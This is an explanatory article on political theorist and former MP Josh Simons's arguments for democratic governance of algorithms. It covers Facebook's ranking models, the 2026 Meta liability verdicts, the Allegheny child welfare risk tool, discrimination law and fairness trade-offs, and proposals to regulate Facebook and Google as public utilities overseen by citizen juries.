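# Josh Simons on the democratic governance of algorithms and AI

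## His career to 2022 and what he saw inside Facebook

Josh Simons (born 1993) is a British political theorist and Labour politician who writes about how democracies should govern algorithms. Princeton University Press published his book, *Algorithms for the People: Democracy in the Age of AI*, in 2023. Its guiding idea is that citizens should take part as equals in governing the systems that shape their common life. His views draw interest partly because he has worked inside both a company and a state that run the kind of system he writes about. Before the book came out, he was a researcher at Facebook (now Meta). He was MP for Makerfield from July 2024 to May 2026, and the minister responsible for digital ID, a planned credential for proving identity, until he resigned from the government in February 2026.

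### From Cambridge to Harvard

Simons read social and political sciences at St John's College, Cambridge, and then worked there as a research assistant to the economist Amartya Sen. In 2015 he joined the Institute for Public Policy Research, a think tank, and later that year became a policy adviser to Jeremy Corbyn, Labour's newly elected left-wing leader. Simons has said he left Corbyn's office because of the party's "persistent failure" to tackle antisemitism, though some press reports linked his departure to a demotion. He later contributed to an investigation of antisemitism in the party by the Equality and Human Rights Commission, Britain's equality regulator.

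He then moved to Harvard for a doctorate in government. In his dissertation, *Algorithms for the People* (Simons, 2021), which he later turned into the book, he asked what the pursuit of a healthy democracy should mean for how a society governs technology, whereas most writing on the subject asks what technology does to democracy. He also brought together two debates that he thought people too often kept apart, one about discrimination by algorithms and the other about the regulation of Facebook and Google. By October 2020 he was a fellow at Harvard's Edmond J. Safra Center for Ethics, according to *Can we make Facebook and Google “democratic utilities?”* (2020), an interview in the Columbia Journalism Review. After the doctorate he held a postdoctoral fellowship at the university. He also stayed involved in British politics, standing for Bury council in 2021 and coming second to a Conservative.

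For roughly the same years, 2018 to 2022, he was also a visiting research scientist at Facebook.

### How the News Feed ranked posts

The fullest early statement of what he made of the company's technology is a paper for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. His co-author was Dipayan Ghosh, a Harvard researcher who had advised both Facebook and the Obama administration. Simons and Ghosh (2020), in *Utilities for Democracy*, start from machine learning, the methods by which a computer finds patterns in past data and uses them to predict new cases. (Simons prefers this term to "AI".)

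Their example is a model called p(click), which predicts the probability that a given user will click on a given advertisement. To build such a model, engineers collect records of a very large number of times someone saw an advertisement, including what the company knew about the person and whether they clicked. A program then adjusts the numbers inside the model until its predictions fit those records as closely as possible. For a new user and a new advertisement, the model produces a probability between 0 and 1. Engineers don't have to write rules about which people should see which advertisements, because the pattern comes from the records.

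If women have tended to click on advertisements for jobs that pay less on average than the ones men click on, the model predicts that they will keep doing so. The system then shows women the lower-paid jobs, and their clicks on those jobs go into the data for the next round of training. Simons and Ghosh call p(click) "a powerful tool for replicating the past". This can happen even if the model never uses a person's sex as an input, which matters a great deal to Simons's later argument about discrimination law.

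Facebook's News Feed, the stream of posts that a user saw on opening the site, used many such predictions at once. As Simons and Ghosh described it in 2020, a typical user had an "inventory" of several thousand stories that Facebook could show at any moment: friends' photos and status updates, and articles or videos from groups the user liked. Hundreds of models each predicted something specific about each story, such as the chance that the user would click on, like or share it. The system then combined the predictions and, in a split second, ranked the stories from most to least likely to engage the user.

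Much of the human choice lies in the combining step. In a toy example with invented numbers and only two models, story A has a 20% chance of a click and a 2% chance of a share, and story B has a 25% chance of a click and a 1% chance of a share. If the designers add the two probabilities, A scores 0.22 and B scores 0.26, so B comes first. If they decide that a share is worth ten clicks, A scores 0.40 and B scores 0.35, so A comes first. Somebody at the company has changed what people see by changing a weight, even though the users and the predictions are the same.

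Because the ranking tended to boost "all kinds of unpleasant content", as Simons and Ghosh put it, Facebook built other models, which it called integrity models, to counteract this. One estimated how likely a post was to be hate speech, and another how likely it was to be false or misleading. The system pushed posts with high scores so far down the feed that effectively nobody saw them. These models also depend on human choices, since someone has to define hate speech before a computer can learn to detect it.

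From this, Simons and Ghosh concluded that the designers of Facebook's ranking and integrity models determine its effect on politics much more than the staff who judge individual posts against the rules. Anyone who wants to hold the company to account therefore has to look at how those models are designed.

### Why he thinks a company cannot govern such a system alone

Simons worked on Facebook's Responsible AI team, as he disclosed in the Brookings paper. CJR called him a former policy adviser at the company, while City AM's *Social media bosses not serious about safety, says MP*, from March 2026, reported that he spent three years on Meta's AI ethics team. By his own account, the team made recommendations about the harms of the company's systems, including addictive ones.

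His objection to corporate self-government has three steps. First, no design is neutral between social groups. Simons and Ghosh cite several studies finding that Facebook's way of defining and detecting hate speech demoted a disproportionate amount of content by African Americans, and they note that conservatives made a similar accusation about its handling of misinformation. Second, designers must take sides on values that citizens dispute. In 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Donald Trump posted a warning that looting would lead to shooting. Twitter hid the post for glorifying violence, Facebook left it up, and people disagreed strongly about which company was right. Third, Facebook could settle such disputes for everyone, with no obligation to represent the disagreement. Simons and Ghosh hold that in a democracy such unilateral control is objectionable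 in itself, "regardless of the particular algorithms or policies Facebook develops".

The argument depends mostly on that last clause. If it is right, better engineers, kinder executives or a stronger ethics team would not solve the problem, because the complaint is about who decides. Simons and Ghosh take the principle from James Madison, a framer of the US constitution, who wrote that nobody should be a judge in his own cause. They also quote Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, who once called Facebook "more like a government than a traditional company", and reply that governments answer to the people they govern.

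An obvious objection is that newspaper editors also decide what to put on the front page, and few people think citizens should govern newspapers. Simons and Ghosh partly accept the comparison. They say that editors of reputable papers weigh the public interest as well as what will sell, and work under professional standards and the law, whereas Facebook and Google set their own standards and tune their rankings to keep people engaged. This doesn't seem quite enough to meet the objection, since plenty of newspapers chase readers too. Their stronger point is about scale. They report that half of Americans got news from Facebook, that it supplied 27% of the outside traffic to news websites, and that by one measure over 70% of all internet traffic passed through sites that Facebook or Google owned. A small magazine with a one-sided editor threatens nobody, because readers can go elsewhere. The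 argument therefore depends on how much people rely on Facebook and Google, which can change, and these figures date from 2020 or earlier.

The same paper makes a more suspicious claim about the companies' motives. It argues that platforms have an incentive to politicise the debate over content moderation (which posts to remove or demote), because that debate draws attention and political will away from competition policy and regulation as public utilities, which would be more expensive for them. There is some sense in this, since a quarrel over whether to take down a politician's post can go on for years without costing the company much revenue. But an incentive is only weak evidence of a strategy, and people on all sides would probably fight about moderation even if the platforms stayed silent. The claim is also in slight tension with the paper's own use of moderation disputes to show why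 control matters.

Simons put his name to all this while working for Facebook. His view that the company should not govern its algorithms alone was on the record years before he left and before any jury had considered its products.

### What he says about children, and what the juries found

In late March 2026 Simons made a different complaint, about how the company had behaved. He told the BBC's Newscast podcast, as City AM reported, that he had quit because the company was not following his team's recommendations. Each decision seemed to him the opposite of what it would have done if it took addictive harms seriously, and he concluded that "they weren't serious" because engagement and revenue mattered more. He described building AI systems to maximise clicks, likes, shares and angry faces as "designing AI to addict people". He has also said that he repeatedly warned the company's leaders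 about the addictive risks its technology posed to children.

This is one participant's recollection, given about four years after he left and a month after he resigned as a minister. It has some support in his conduct, because he answered questions under oath when lawyers in the American litigation over social media harms took his deposition. City AM says that he "testified in the case" that had just ended in Los Angeles, which is compatible with this because a deposition is a form of testimony. But Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026), which describes five weeks of evidence from therapists, engineers, executives and the plaintiff, does not mention him, so it would be a mistake to read the verdict as a ruling on his story.

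The plaintiff in Los Angeles, called K.G.M. in court papers, was 20. She said she had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11, and that compulsive use had contributed to her depression and body dysmorphia. Section 230, a US law, protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so her lawyers attacked design features instead: infinite scroll, constant notifications, autoplaying videos and beauty filters. They showed the jury internal Meta documents, one of which recorded that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, although the minimum age was 13.

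On 25 March 2026 the jury found against both Meta and Google. The jurors answered yes to all seven questions on the Superior Court of California's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026). They found that Meta was negligent in the design or operation of Instagram and that this negligence was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M. They also found that Meta knew, or reasonably should have known, that the product was likely to be dangerous to minors, that it failed to warn of this adequately, and that this failure was also a substantial factor in the harm. None of the seven questions concerned addiction or what executives intended. But the jury also awarded $3 million in punitive damages on top of $3 million in compensation, with Meta to pay 70% of the total. "We wanted them to feel it," one juror told reporters. California law reserves punitive damages for malice, oppression or fraud, so the jurors evidently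 thought the companies had been worse than careless.

The case partly supports Simons's account. It concerned design rather than individual posts, and in 2020 he and Ghosh had argued that the company's power lay in design. A finding that Meta knew or should have known of the danger is consistent with his claim that people inside were warning about it, but it doesn't establish that he warned anyone or that leaders overruled his team. Most of the features the lawyers singled out were parts of the interface, while his complaint is about the models that choose what to show.

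Meta replied that teen mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app", and that it remained confident in its record of protecting teenagers online. At trial, the companies had cited medical records indicating that K.G.M. suffered abuse at home, and had pointed out that her therapist never recorded social media as a cause of her problems. In June, a California judge rejected the companies' request to set the verdict aside, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reported that Meta then appealed.

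A New Mexico jury had reached its own verdict on 24 March, in a case the state brought under consumer protection law. PBS's *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children* (2026) reports that the jury found Meta had broken the state's Unfair Practices Act, on accusations that included hiding what it knew about child sexual exploitation. Newsday reported that the jurors agreed Meta had made false or misleading statements and taken unfair advantage of children's inexperience. They counted thousands of violations and set a penalty of $375 million, less than a fifth of what the state wanted. The case was mainly about whether Meta had misled the public and exploited children, so this verdict bears even less directly on what happened to the Responsible AI team's advice.

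The larger sums came later in the year. ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026) reports that in early August the New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay a further $567 million and to limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month. On 26 August Meta settled with 48 states, agreeing to pay up to $18 billion and to change how it runs its platforms. The settlement came two weeks into a trial in Oakland at which Zuckerberg would probably have testified, so no jury ruled on the states' claim that Meta had deliberately designed features to addict children. New Mexico and Florida stayed out of the deal, and other cases against Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube continued.

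## Why he calls prediction political and finds discrimination law too narrow

The lawsuits against Meta concerned whether the company had been careless or dishonest. Simons's book is about a problem that would remain even if everyone who built a predictive system were careful and honest, because someone would still have to decide what the system should predict and what should follow from its predictions. Chapters 1 to 4 cover machine learning, fairness, discrimination and political equality, and chapters 5 to 8 cover Facebook, Google and their regulation. The first half is as much about public bodies as companies, and one of its main cases is a county office in Pennsylvania that investigates child abuse.

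### Where the choices enter

When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect to Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, a call screener decides whether the county should investigate. The screener enters details of the case into a computer system, and the Allegheny Family Screening Tool returns a risk score. Simons takes this example from *Automating Inequality* (2018), by the political scientist Virginia Eubanks.

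He calls prediction political because people who build such a tool have to favour some interests and values over others, and they can't use technical skill to decide which. The biggest choice is probably the target, the thing the model predicts. The county wants to know which children are in danger, but it has no complete record of that, so the designers had to pick something it does record. According to *Potential Biased Outcomes on Child Welfare and Racial Minorities in New Zealand* (2023), the first version predicted whether someone would report the child again and whether the authorities would place the child in care. Racial prejudice affected who got reported, so a model of future reports overrepresented black children. The second version dropped that target and kept placement, which WNYC's *The Biases Behind Predictive Algorithms for Child Welfare Tracking* describes as foster care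 within two years. Placement is still a record of what officials did, and only indirectly a record of harm, even if it looks like a better target than reports.

The designers also choose the data and the variables. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) points out that some of the available information comes from families' earlier dealings with public services. A family that has relied on public help therefore has a longer record than one that paid for the same help privately, and the designers have to decide how much of that record the model should use.

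Then someone has to set thresholds. In Allegheny, a score above one threshold makes an investigation mandatory, while a score below another means no investigation by default. Staff can override the tool, but the county documents and reviews their overrides. A lower threshold for investigation catches more abuse but also sends investigators to more families who have done nothing wrong, which can be traumatic. No one can work out from data alone how many needless investigations are justified to find one child whom the county would otherwise have missed.

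*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites research that reached a similar conclusion about Allegheny, that the developers' design decisions work as policy choices outside democratic oversight. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) records, however, that two researchers analysed the tool's ethics before the county deployed it, and that independent evaluators studied its effects afterwards. Simons wants more than this, because he thinks expert review cannot replace giving citizens a say.

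### Why fairness measures don't settle the matter

Klikauer (2025), in his *Review of Josh Simons' Book "Algorithms for the People"*, quotes the book's view that machine learning is "about society, not mathematics". This suggests that a tool could pass the many statistical tests of fairness that computer scientists have proposed and still raise political questions.

The tests conflict. In an invented example, a tool screens 100 families from each of two groups. Fifty families in group A and 20 in group B would go on to harm a child. In both groups the tool catches 80% of those families, and 80% of the families it flags would do harm. By these two measures it treats the groups identically. But it flags 10 of the 50 harmless families in group A, or 20%, and only 4 of the 80 in group B, or 5%, so a harmless family in group A is four times as likely to face an investigation. When the underlying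 rates differ, no useful tool that makes mistakes can equalise all three measures, so somebody has to decide which one matters most.

The measures also don't test whether the target is the right thing to predict. If courts remove poor children from their homes too readily, a tool could predict removals equally well for every group and still repeat the courts' mistakes.

Simons had made a related point about Ofqual, England's exam regulator, in *We need an Accountability for Algorithms Act* (2020), a Prospect article written with the barrister Helen Mountfield. When exams were cancelled that year because of Covid-19, Ofqual's algorithm adjusted pupils' grades using past results in the same subject at the same school. Simons and Mountfield deny that the algorithm was biased in the usual sense, since it reflected real gaps in attainment. They object that a strong pupil at a weak school lost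 the chance to do better than earlier pupils had done, which is why even accurate predictions can be a bad basis for a decision.

### Two ideas inside discrimination law

In *A More Equal Future?*, Simons and Eli Frankel (2022) argue that the ban on discrimination, which lawyers would say already settles much of this, contains two principles that can conflict. Anti-classification is the principle that decisions should not use protected characteristics at all, meaning traits such as sex or race on which the law restricts differences in treatment. Anti-subordination is the principle that decisions should not keep one social group under the power of another, whatever criteria they use.

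A shop sign that bans black customers violates both principles. A literacy or education requirement for a job is harder to judge. It violates anti-classification if the employer chose it as a cover for excluding people by race or sex, rather than for a proper reason. Whether it violates anti-subordination depends on how it affects the relations of power between groups. The two principles may therefore lead to different answers about the same requirement.

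Simons and Frankel argue that, with machine learning, the principles can require opposite actions. They return to the kind of job-advertising system that Simons described in his paper with Ghosh, and imagine an owner who wants it to stop steering women towards worse-paid work. They give no figures, so the ones here are invented.

A platform has 1,000 women and 1,000 men, and shows each one job advertisement. Office jobs pay $30,000 and factory jobs pay $45,000. In the past, women clicked on 6% of the office advertisements they saw and 4% of the factory ones, and for men the rates were reversed. A model that uses each user's gender and is trained only to maximize clicks will show every woman an office job and every man a factory job.

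Now the engineers delete gender from the data. The data still include which pages people like, and 900 of the women and 100 of the men share one pattern of likes. This group has clicked on 5.8% of office advertisements and 4.2% of factory ones, so the model shows its members office jobs. The pattern acts as a proxy for gender, so nine in ten women still see the lower-paid job.

To do much better, the engineers have to bring gender back and use it deliberately. For example, they could make the system show the factory job to 40% of women and 60% of men.

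| Design | Women shown the factory job | Men shown the factory job | Gap in average advertised pay | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender used, aiming only for clicks | 0 | 1,000 | $15,000 | 120 |
| Gender removed | 100 | 900 | $12,000 | 116 |
| Gender used to narrow the gap | 400 | 600 | $3,000 | 104 |

Simons and Frankel describe the remedy as including gender in the training data and the model. The example suggests that this is incomplete, since a model that includes gender and aims only for clicks produces the widest gap. Including gender helps only if someone also instructs the system to narrow the gap. With that instruction, the platform in the example gets about a tenth fewer clicks than it would with gender removed, so a company has a commercial reason not to give the instruction unless the law pressures it to.

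### Does US law really forbid the correction?

In their story, the platform's lawyers advise that US law prohibits the correction because it uses gender to decide who sees which advertisement. A page later, Simons and Frankel say only that the law "may" prevent it, which is more accurate.

Correcting biased models does carry a legal risk. *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020) had already warned that the Supreme Court's anti-classification cases might block the standard technical remedies, most of which depend on knowing who belongs to which group. A chapter in the Harvard Law Review, *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI*, reviews the two decisions that matter most. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven had thrown out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because of large racial disparities, and the Court held that this was itself intentional discrimination. In *Students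 for Fair Admissions* (2023), decided after Simons and Frankel wrote, it ruled that universities may not count race as a plus in admissions.

But under *Ricci*, an employer may also consider how to design a fair test before giving it to anyone. Several scholars read this as allowing engineers to consider race while they design and test a model, which is roughly what the imagined platform wants to do with gender. In June 2022, two months after Simons and Frankel published, the federal government sued Meta because its system was showing housing advertisements to different racial groups at different rates. Meta settled and agreed to add a second algorithm that rebalances the results. A housing settlement doesn't establish that the same correction would be lawful for jobs, but it is hard to reconcile with the unqualified claim that US law forbids correcting outcomes by group.

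Simons and Frankel's broader fear was that anti-classification would "slowly suffocate" anti-subordination, and the federal government has moved in the direction they expected. The nearest thing to anti-subordination in American law is the disparate-impact claim, which challenges practices that fall much harder on one group and requires no proof of intent. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, which told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed such rules from its regulations for organisations that receive federal money. Employees could still sue for disparate impact, because neither step repealed the provision that Congress wrote into the main employment discrimination statute in 1991.

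Simons's preference for looking at outcomes was fairly common among state and federal legislators drafting AI bills, even as the courts grew less receptive to it. The Harvard chapter surveys 75 bills introduced between January 2022 and September 2024, and finds that about 82% of those focused on discrimination would regulate a system's results, usually by requiring tests or audits.

His diagnosis is mainly about America. Simons and Frankel concede that British courts have narrowed discrimination law less, and they quote Lady Hale, a former president of the UK Supreme Court, on how British equality legislation tends to strengthen protection over time.

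### Political equality and the duties that follow from it

If the two principles conflict, Simons appeals to the book's guiding ideal of political equality, by which he means citizens taking part as equals. He and Frankel draw on Danielle Allen, a political theorist at Harvard, who argues that social and economic injustice can undermine this equality even where everyone can vote. In the job example, women who keep missing out on better-paid work might end up with less time for public life and less influence over it, and local decisions might then go against them.

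On this view, an inequality matters most when it threatens to become a lasting barrier to taking part as a citizen. Simons and Frankel think a baker who refuses to make wedding cakes for gay couples commits a serious wrong, but one that, unlike discrimination in housing or jobs, doesn't obviously threaten political equality. What an organisation owes should depend on how far it controls things people need to function as citizens, not on whether it is public or private, so a mortgage lender would owe more than a website that recommends furniture. Special treatment should help only disadvantaged groups, so the history of women's disadvantage justifies measures for women but not the same measures for men. Where someone lives might also count as a ground for protection, if living in a poor area keeps people from taking part.

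A reader could easily accept all this and still doubt that political equality is the right test for a regulator. Many steps lie between a job advertisement and a weaker political voice, and Simons and Frankel illustrate them with a hypothetical city instead of measuring them. Lower pay also seems bad for a woman even if she votes and attends every council meeting. Simons and Frankel say that citizens should keep arguing about which inequalities threaten political equality, which is consistent with their view of democracy but gives a company little idea of what it must do next year.

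In the book, Simons calls for an AI Equality Act that would create positive equality duties. These are legal duties to show reasonable efforts not to deepen social inequality and, in some settings, to reduce it. He had been working towards this for several years. In the Prospect article, he and Mountfield had asked for an Accountability for Algorithms Act with similar duties on public and private bodies. *Machine Learning and the Meaning of Equal Treatment* (2021), which he wrote with Sophia Adams Bhatti and Adrian Weller, then compared three policies: continuing to insist on blindness to difference, letting institutions use protected characteristics in a few approved fields, and having government impose positive duties.

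Under the duties Simons and Frankel describe, an organisation would compare alternative designs before launching a system, estimate how each would affect different groups, and take reasonable steps to deal with disparities. If it used a protected characteristic in doing so, with strong evidence that this would reduce inequality, the law would presume that it had not discriminated. Large companies such as Facebook or the big lenders might have to write equality impact assessments for all their major systems and send them to a regulator, while a start-up might only have to do an annual evaluation and keep it on file. Most of the checking would therefore happen before anyone was harmed, whereas a discrimination suit comes afterwards.

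Britain already has something like this, and Simons and Frankel suggest it as a model. The Equality Act 2010 created the public sector equality duty, which covers public bodies and private ones carrying out public functions. In everything they do, they must give "due regard" to ending unlawful discrimination, widening opportunity and improving relations between social groups. In 2020 the Court of Appeal applied the duty to facial recognition, ruling that South Wales Police had breached it by failing to check properly whether its software was biased by race or sex.

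Simons would extend the British model to private companies in defined sectors and legally protect them when they use protected characteristics. He would also require more than due regard, since a public body can consider equality carefully and still leave a disparity in place. How much more is less clear. In the paper with Frankel, organisations must show that they took reasonable steps "to consider how best to advance equality", which is close to the existing duty. In the book, they must try to avoid compounding inequality and sometimes to reduce it. What the duty required in practice would depend almost entirely on what a regulator or court counted as reasonable.

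Simons and Frankel want to narrow the ordinary ban on discrimination to direct discrimination, because the positive duties would cover the rest. A country that narrowed the ban first and never adopted the duties would have weaker protection than before, and recent American policy makes this a practical concern.

### Lily Hu on the human caseworker

In *Politics All the Way Down*, a review for Boston Review (2024), the philosopher Lily Hu calls Simons's book excellent and agrees that machine learning is political. Simons says that algorithms raise the stakes because they make decisions at enormous scale and speed, but Hu doubts that this is true of Allegheny. In her view, the tool reveals stakes that already existed, because the county's decisions about which families to investigate mattered just as much, and were just as much the public's business, when human staff made them alone.

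She also thinks he idealises the people the tool might displace. His thought experiment features a caseworker with empathy and knowledge of the local context, who has learned about racism in the welfare system. Real caseworkers have bad days, low pay and biases of their own. Hu cites the legal scholar Dorothy Roberts, who describes American child welfare as "benevolent terror" against the communities it is supposed to serve, with caseworkers searching homes, rarely with a warrant. Hu says that if Simons had started from Roberts's caseworker, he might have seen benefits as well as dangers in limiting human discretion.

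Research on how staff use these tools partly supports both Simons and Hu. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* cites a study of Allegheny which found that the tool's own recommendations were racially biased and that workers reduced the bias by overriding them, so Simons's conscientious caseworker has some basis in evidence. But *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in which access to a risk tool reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. The estimates are imprecise, but at face value they suggest that the disparities may have disappeared. Hu says Simons left this possibility out of his discussion of Allegheny.

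A third finding counts against the argument from scale. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Wildeman (2026) used verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers ignored mid-range scores and paid attention to very high or low ones. When a score conflicted with their own judgment, they explained it away by saying the algorithm relied too much on history and lacked context, and they seldom changed their decisions to match it. If that is typical, a tool that advises staff has less power over families than its reach would suggest. The argument is stronger for systems such as the News Feed, where no human reviews each decision.

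The book contains a partial answer to Hu, and she quotes much of that answer. Simons writes that machine learning "often surfaces disagreements about previously implicit or ignored values", because designers have to state a goal that a human office could leave vague. This is very close to Hu's claim that algorithms reveal the stakes. He also says that democratic governance could use algorithms to empower experienced staff and promote social equality. His main conclusion, that citizens should argue openly about what an institution is for, doesn't depend on caseworkers being kind or on the stakes having risen.

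Her objection is more serious for the proposed law. As Hu describes it, the AI Equality Act would bind institutions that use predictive tools. A child welfare office could avoid the new duties by going back to unaided human judgement, even if its staff treated poor families worse than the tool had. The Harvard Law Review chapter raises the same problem about special rules for AI and favours one standard for people and machines. Britain's public sector duty already applies to everything a public body does, with or without an algorithm.

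## His case for regulating Facebook and Google as public utilities

Simons's proposed AI Equality Act would impose duties on mortgage lenders as well as Facebook. He wants stricter regulation for Facebook and Google because he thinks they hold infrastructural power, meaning control over systems that others depend on and that shape the terms of their common life. He would treat them as public utilities, businesses that the law subjects to special public oversight because people depend on what they control. He set this out with Dipayan Ghosh in the August 2020 Brookings paper and developed it in the second half of his 2023 book. As the two disclosed in the paper, Facebook was paying Simons as a consultant at the time, and both Facebook and Google gave Brookings general funding.

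### From ranking to public accountability

Simons and Ghosh start from how much people rely on ranking systems such as News Feed and Google's search. Google had nearly 24 billion pages to rank when one of them searched for "home". They cite estimates that 95% of search traffic goes to the first page of results and 33% to the top result, so most people will never see a site that Google ranks low. Because citizens use these systems to find news, to organise and to argue about politics, they conclude that the rankings have become infrastructure for public debate.

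The next two premises come from Simons's case against corporate self-government: no ranking is neutral, and the companies alone choose how to rank. He and Ghosh add the principle that in a democracy, private powers that shape the basic terms of citizens' common life should answer to the public. They conclude that the public should have authority over how the companies design their rankings.

Some of the evidence for the claim about reliance is poor. The figure of over 70% of internet traffic comes from a blogger's 2017 analysis of data from Parse.ly, a company that measures audiences for publishers. The number caused controversy when Senator Elizabeth Warren used it, according to a footnote in the Brookings paper. In *Big Tech, Algorithmic Power, and Democratic Control*, the political theorist Ugur Aytac gives about the same share, but only for the traffic that news websites receive from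 elsewhere. Yet the book repeats the broader claim, according to the page references in Klikauer's review. The claim that half of Americans got news from Facebook also rests on a 2017 survey, and both figures predate most of TikTok's growth.

Aytac gives a better example of dependence. In 2016 Facebook began ranking posts by friends and family above posts by publishers, and news outlets became much less visible. The outlets had no say in the change and could not easily avoid its effects.

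### The older idea of a utility

Simons and Ghosh want to revive a wider meaning of "utility" than the one most people now have in mind, which is a natural monopoly such as a water company whose pipes would be too expensive for a rival to duplicate. In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), the US Supreme Court upheld a state law that capped what grain warehouses could charge. Nine firms controlled the warehouses in Chicago, through which much of the Midwest's grain had to pass. The Court held that such a business was "affected with a public interest", so the state could regulate it even though private investors owned it.

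Progressive-era reformers built on this in the early 20th century. In 1926 the economist John Maurice Clark counted radio, flood prevention and public health as public utilities, alongside electricity and the telephone. Control could range from setting prices to public ownership, depending on what people needed protection from.

On this view, Facebook could be a utility without being a natural monopoly, and Simons and Ghosh take no firm position on whether it is one. In their October 2020 interview with CJR, however, Ghosh argued that Facebook was a monopoly, with more than half of several markets and as much as 90% of some, while Simons emphasized how control over "social infrastructure" concentrates social and political power.

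The legal history is messier than Simons and Ghosh suggest. To show how far the *Munn* doctrine reached, they quote Justice John Marshall Harlan on the public's rights in places of amusement, but he was dissenting in an 1883 case in which the majority struck down federal civil rights protections. In 1927 the Court used *Munn*'s phrase "affected with a public interest" to limit regulation, ruling that New York could not cap the resale price of theatre tickets because theatres did not fit that description. By 1934 it had stopped treating businesses affected with a public interest as a closed class. The phrase is broad enough to cover Facebook, but so broad that it gives legislatures no clear limit on what to regulate.

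### Why he wants competition policy as well

Many critics of the companies would rather break them up. Simons and Ghosh think governments don't have to choose between antitrust (the American term for competition law) and utility rules. If Facebook had to sell Instagram, both companies could still design their feeds to get clicks without asking anyone. Utility rules regulate the design directly, but they don't stop a dominant company from buying its next rival. Aytac adds that splitting a social network destroys part of its value, which comes from having much of the public in one place.

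Simons and Ghosh therefore also want stronger antitrust law. Courts would require less proof from plaintiffs, and would presume that a dominant platform's acquisitions harm competition unless the platform showed otherwise. They think existing law works poorly because users pay no price for a court to examine, and because a company can usually present a suspicious change as an improvement. Google did this during a federal investigation of its search results, which ended in 2013.

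### What the companies would have to do

Simons and Ghosh propose four obligations, probably in a federal law that allows the details to change. One is to respect public values such as equal access, non-discrimination, safety and privacy. For example, Facebook would have to rebuild its advertising model so that it no longer steered women towards worse-paid jobs, even if that made the model somewhat less efficient.

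Simons also calls for transparency, with different information for different groups. Citizens would get an explanation of what a ranking is meant to do and summary statistics on its results, but not source code, which few people could use. Regulators could demand the training data, the inputs and the outcome each model predicts. Researchers vetted by regulators could check whether the systems worked as the companies claimed.

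The companies would also have to build firewalls between their advertising business and the people who govern public debate, as newspapers do between their sales departments and newsrooms. A company that ran a marketplace, such as Google's exchange for online advertisements, could not also compete in it. Simons and Ghosh admit in a footnote that newspapers' firewalls have not always worked. Facebook's could be even weaker, because the ranking team would know that the company earns more when people stay longer, even if a firewall stopped sales executives from giving the team orders.

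Simons and Ghosh call democratic governance the most critical obligation. Nearly everyone wants a railway to carry people cheaply and fairly, but citizens disagree about what a feed of political news should favour. They therefore want citizens to take part in these decisions through citizen juries and through mini-publics, which are small panels where citizens deliberate with officials and experts.

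In the book, as Hu explains in Boston Review, Simons argues that the exchange of ideas is so central to self-government that handing control of it to state-appointed regulators would itself threaten political equality. He calls instead for democratic utilities, which citizens would help govern alongside state regulators, through citizens' assemblies and mini-publics. The companies would also have to change how they make decisions internally.

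### One ranking decision

Simons and Ghosh describe the parts of this system but don't show how it would handle a specific decision. Facebook's 2016 change is a reasonable test case. Suppose the company again wants to rank friends and family above publishers.

Behind the firewall, the feed's designers would have to judge the change without asking the sales side how much revenue it would bring in. They would estimate who gains and who loses, such as whether small local papers lose more readers than national ones, and publish an explanation of the new ranking's purpose. The regulator could compare that explanation with the models and data. A mini-public might then question engineers, publishers and users, and Facebook could release the recordings.

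Next, a citizen jury would vote. If a majority approved, the change would go ahead, and if not, Facebook would have to make a different proposal. The same jury or a new one could revisit the decision once there was evidence of how the change had affected people's news.

Simons and Ghosh suggest this kind of vote for changes to the rules on prohibited content, so using it for ranking is an extension. Companies adjust their rankings constantly and no jury could consider every adjustment, so somebody would have to choose which ones matter. In the Brookings paper, regulators and executives agree on the agendas of the mini-publics. This gives them a good deal of control over what citizens discuss, although citizens are supposed to check both groups.

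Facebook tried a cruder form of democracy from 2009, when it began letting users vote on changes to its policies, with the result binding only if 30% took part. In the last vote, in 2012, fewer than 700,000 of about a billion users voted. Most opposed the company's plan, which included abolishing the votes, but Facebook went ahead with it. A jury chosen at random and given time to study the question avoids the turnout problem, but it works only if the company has to obey it.

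Aytac notes that Simons and Ghosh's proposal is brief and offers a fuller version. His citizen boards would be part of the companies' governance structures, with members chosen at random. The boards could make binding decisions and recruit their own experts, so they would not have to rely on the companies' engineers to tell them what is possible.

### State control, free services and profit

Most critics will probably worry first about the state controlling speech. Simons and Ghosh add to this worry by citing the Radio Act of 1927 as a model. The act required American broadcasters to serve the public interest, and they note that those that don't may lose their rights. In September 2025 Brendan Carr, chairman of the agency that now licenses broadcasters, threatened action over remarks by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel, and ABC took his show off the air for several days. A government with similar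 powers over Facebook's News Feed could do far more damage.

This makes Simons's distrust of regulators in the book look wise. Aytac compares politicians who control rankings to a defendant who picks his own jury. He argues that citizens chosen by lot are harder to lobby and don't have to worry about re-election. But voters can't remove them, and Aytac cites the philosopher Cristina Lafont's objection that giving such panels power over policy undermines democratic legitimacy. Simons can reply that a jury's decisions would be provisional and that elected legislators would write the law behind them. That reply helps, but it also gives politicians a role again.

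The First Amendment is a harder obstacle. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court reasoned that a platform engages in protected expression when it curates a feed by its own content standards, and that a state may not override those choices to improve the balance of views. The Court did not decide whether the same protection covers algorithms that respond only to users' behaviour. A jury whose veto had the force of law would very likely face a First Amendment challenge, while the transparency rules would have a better chance of surviving one.

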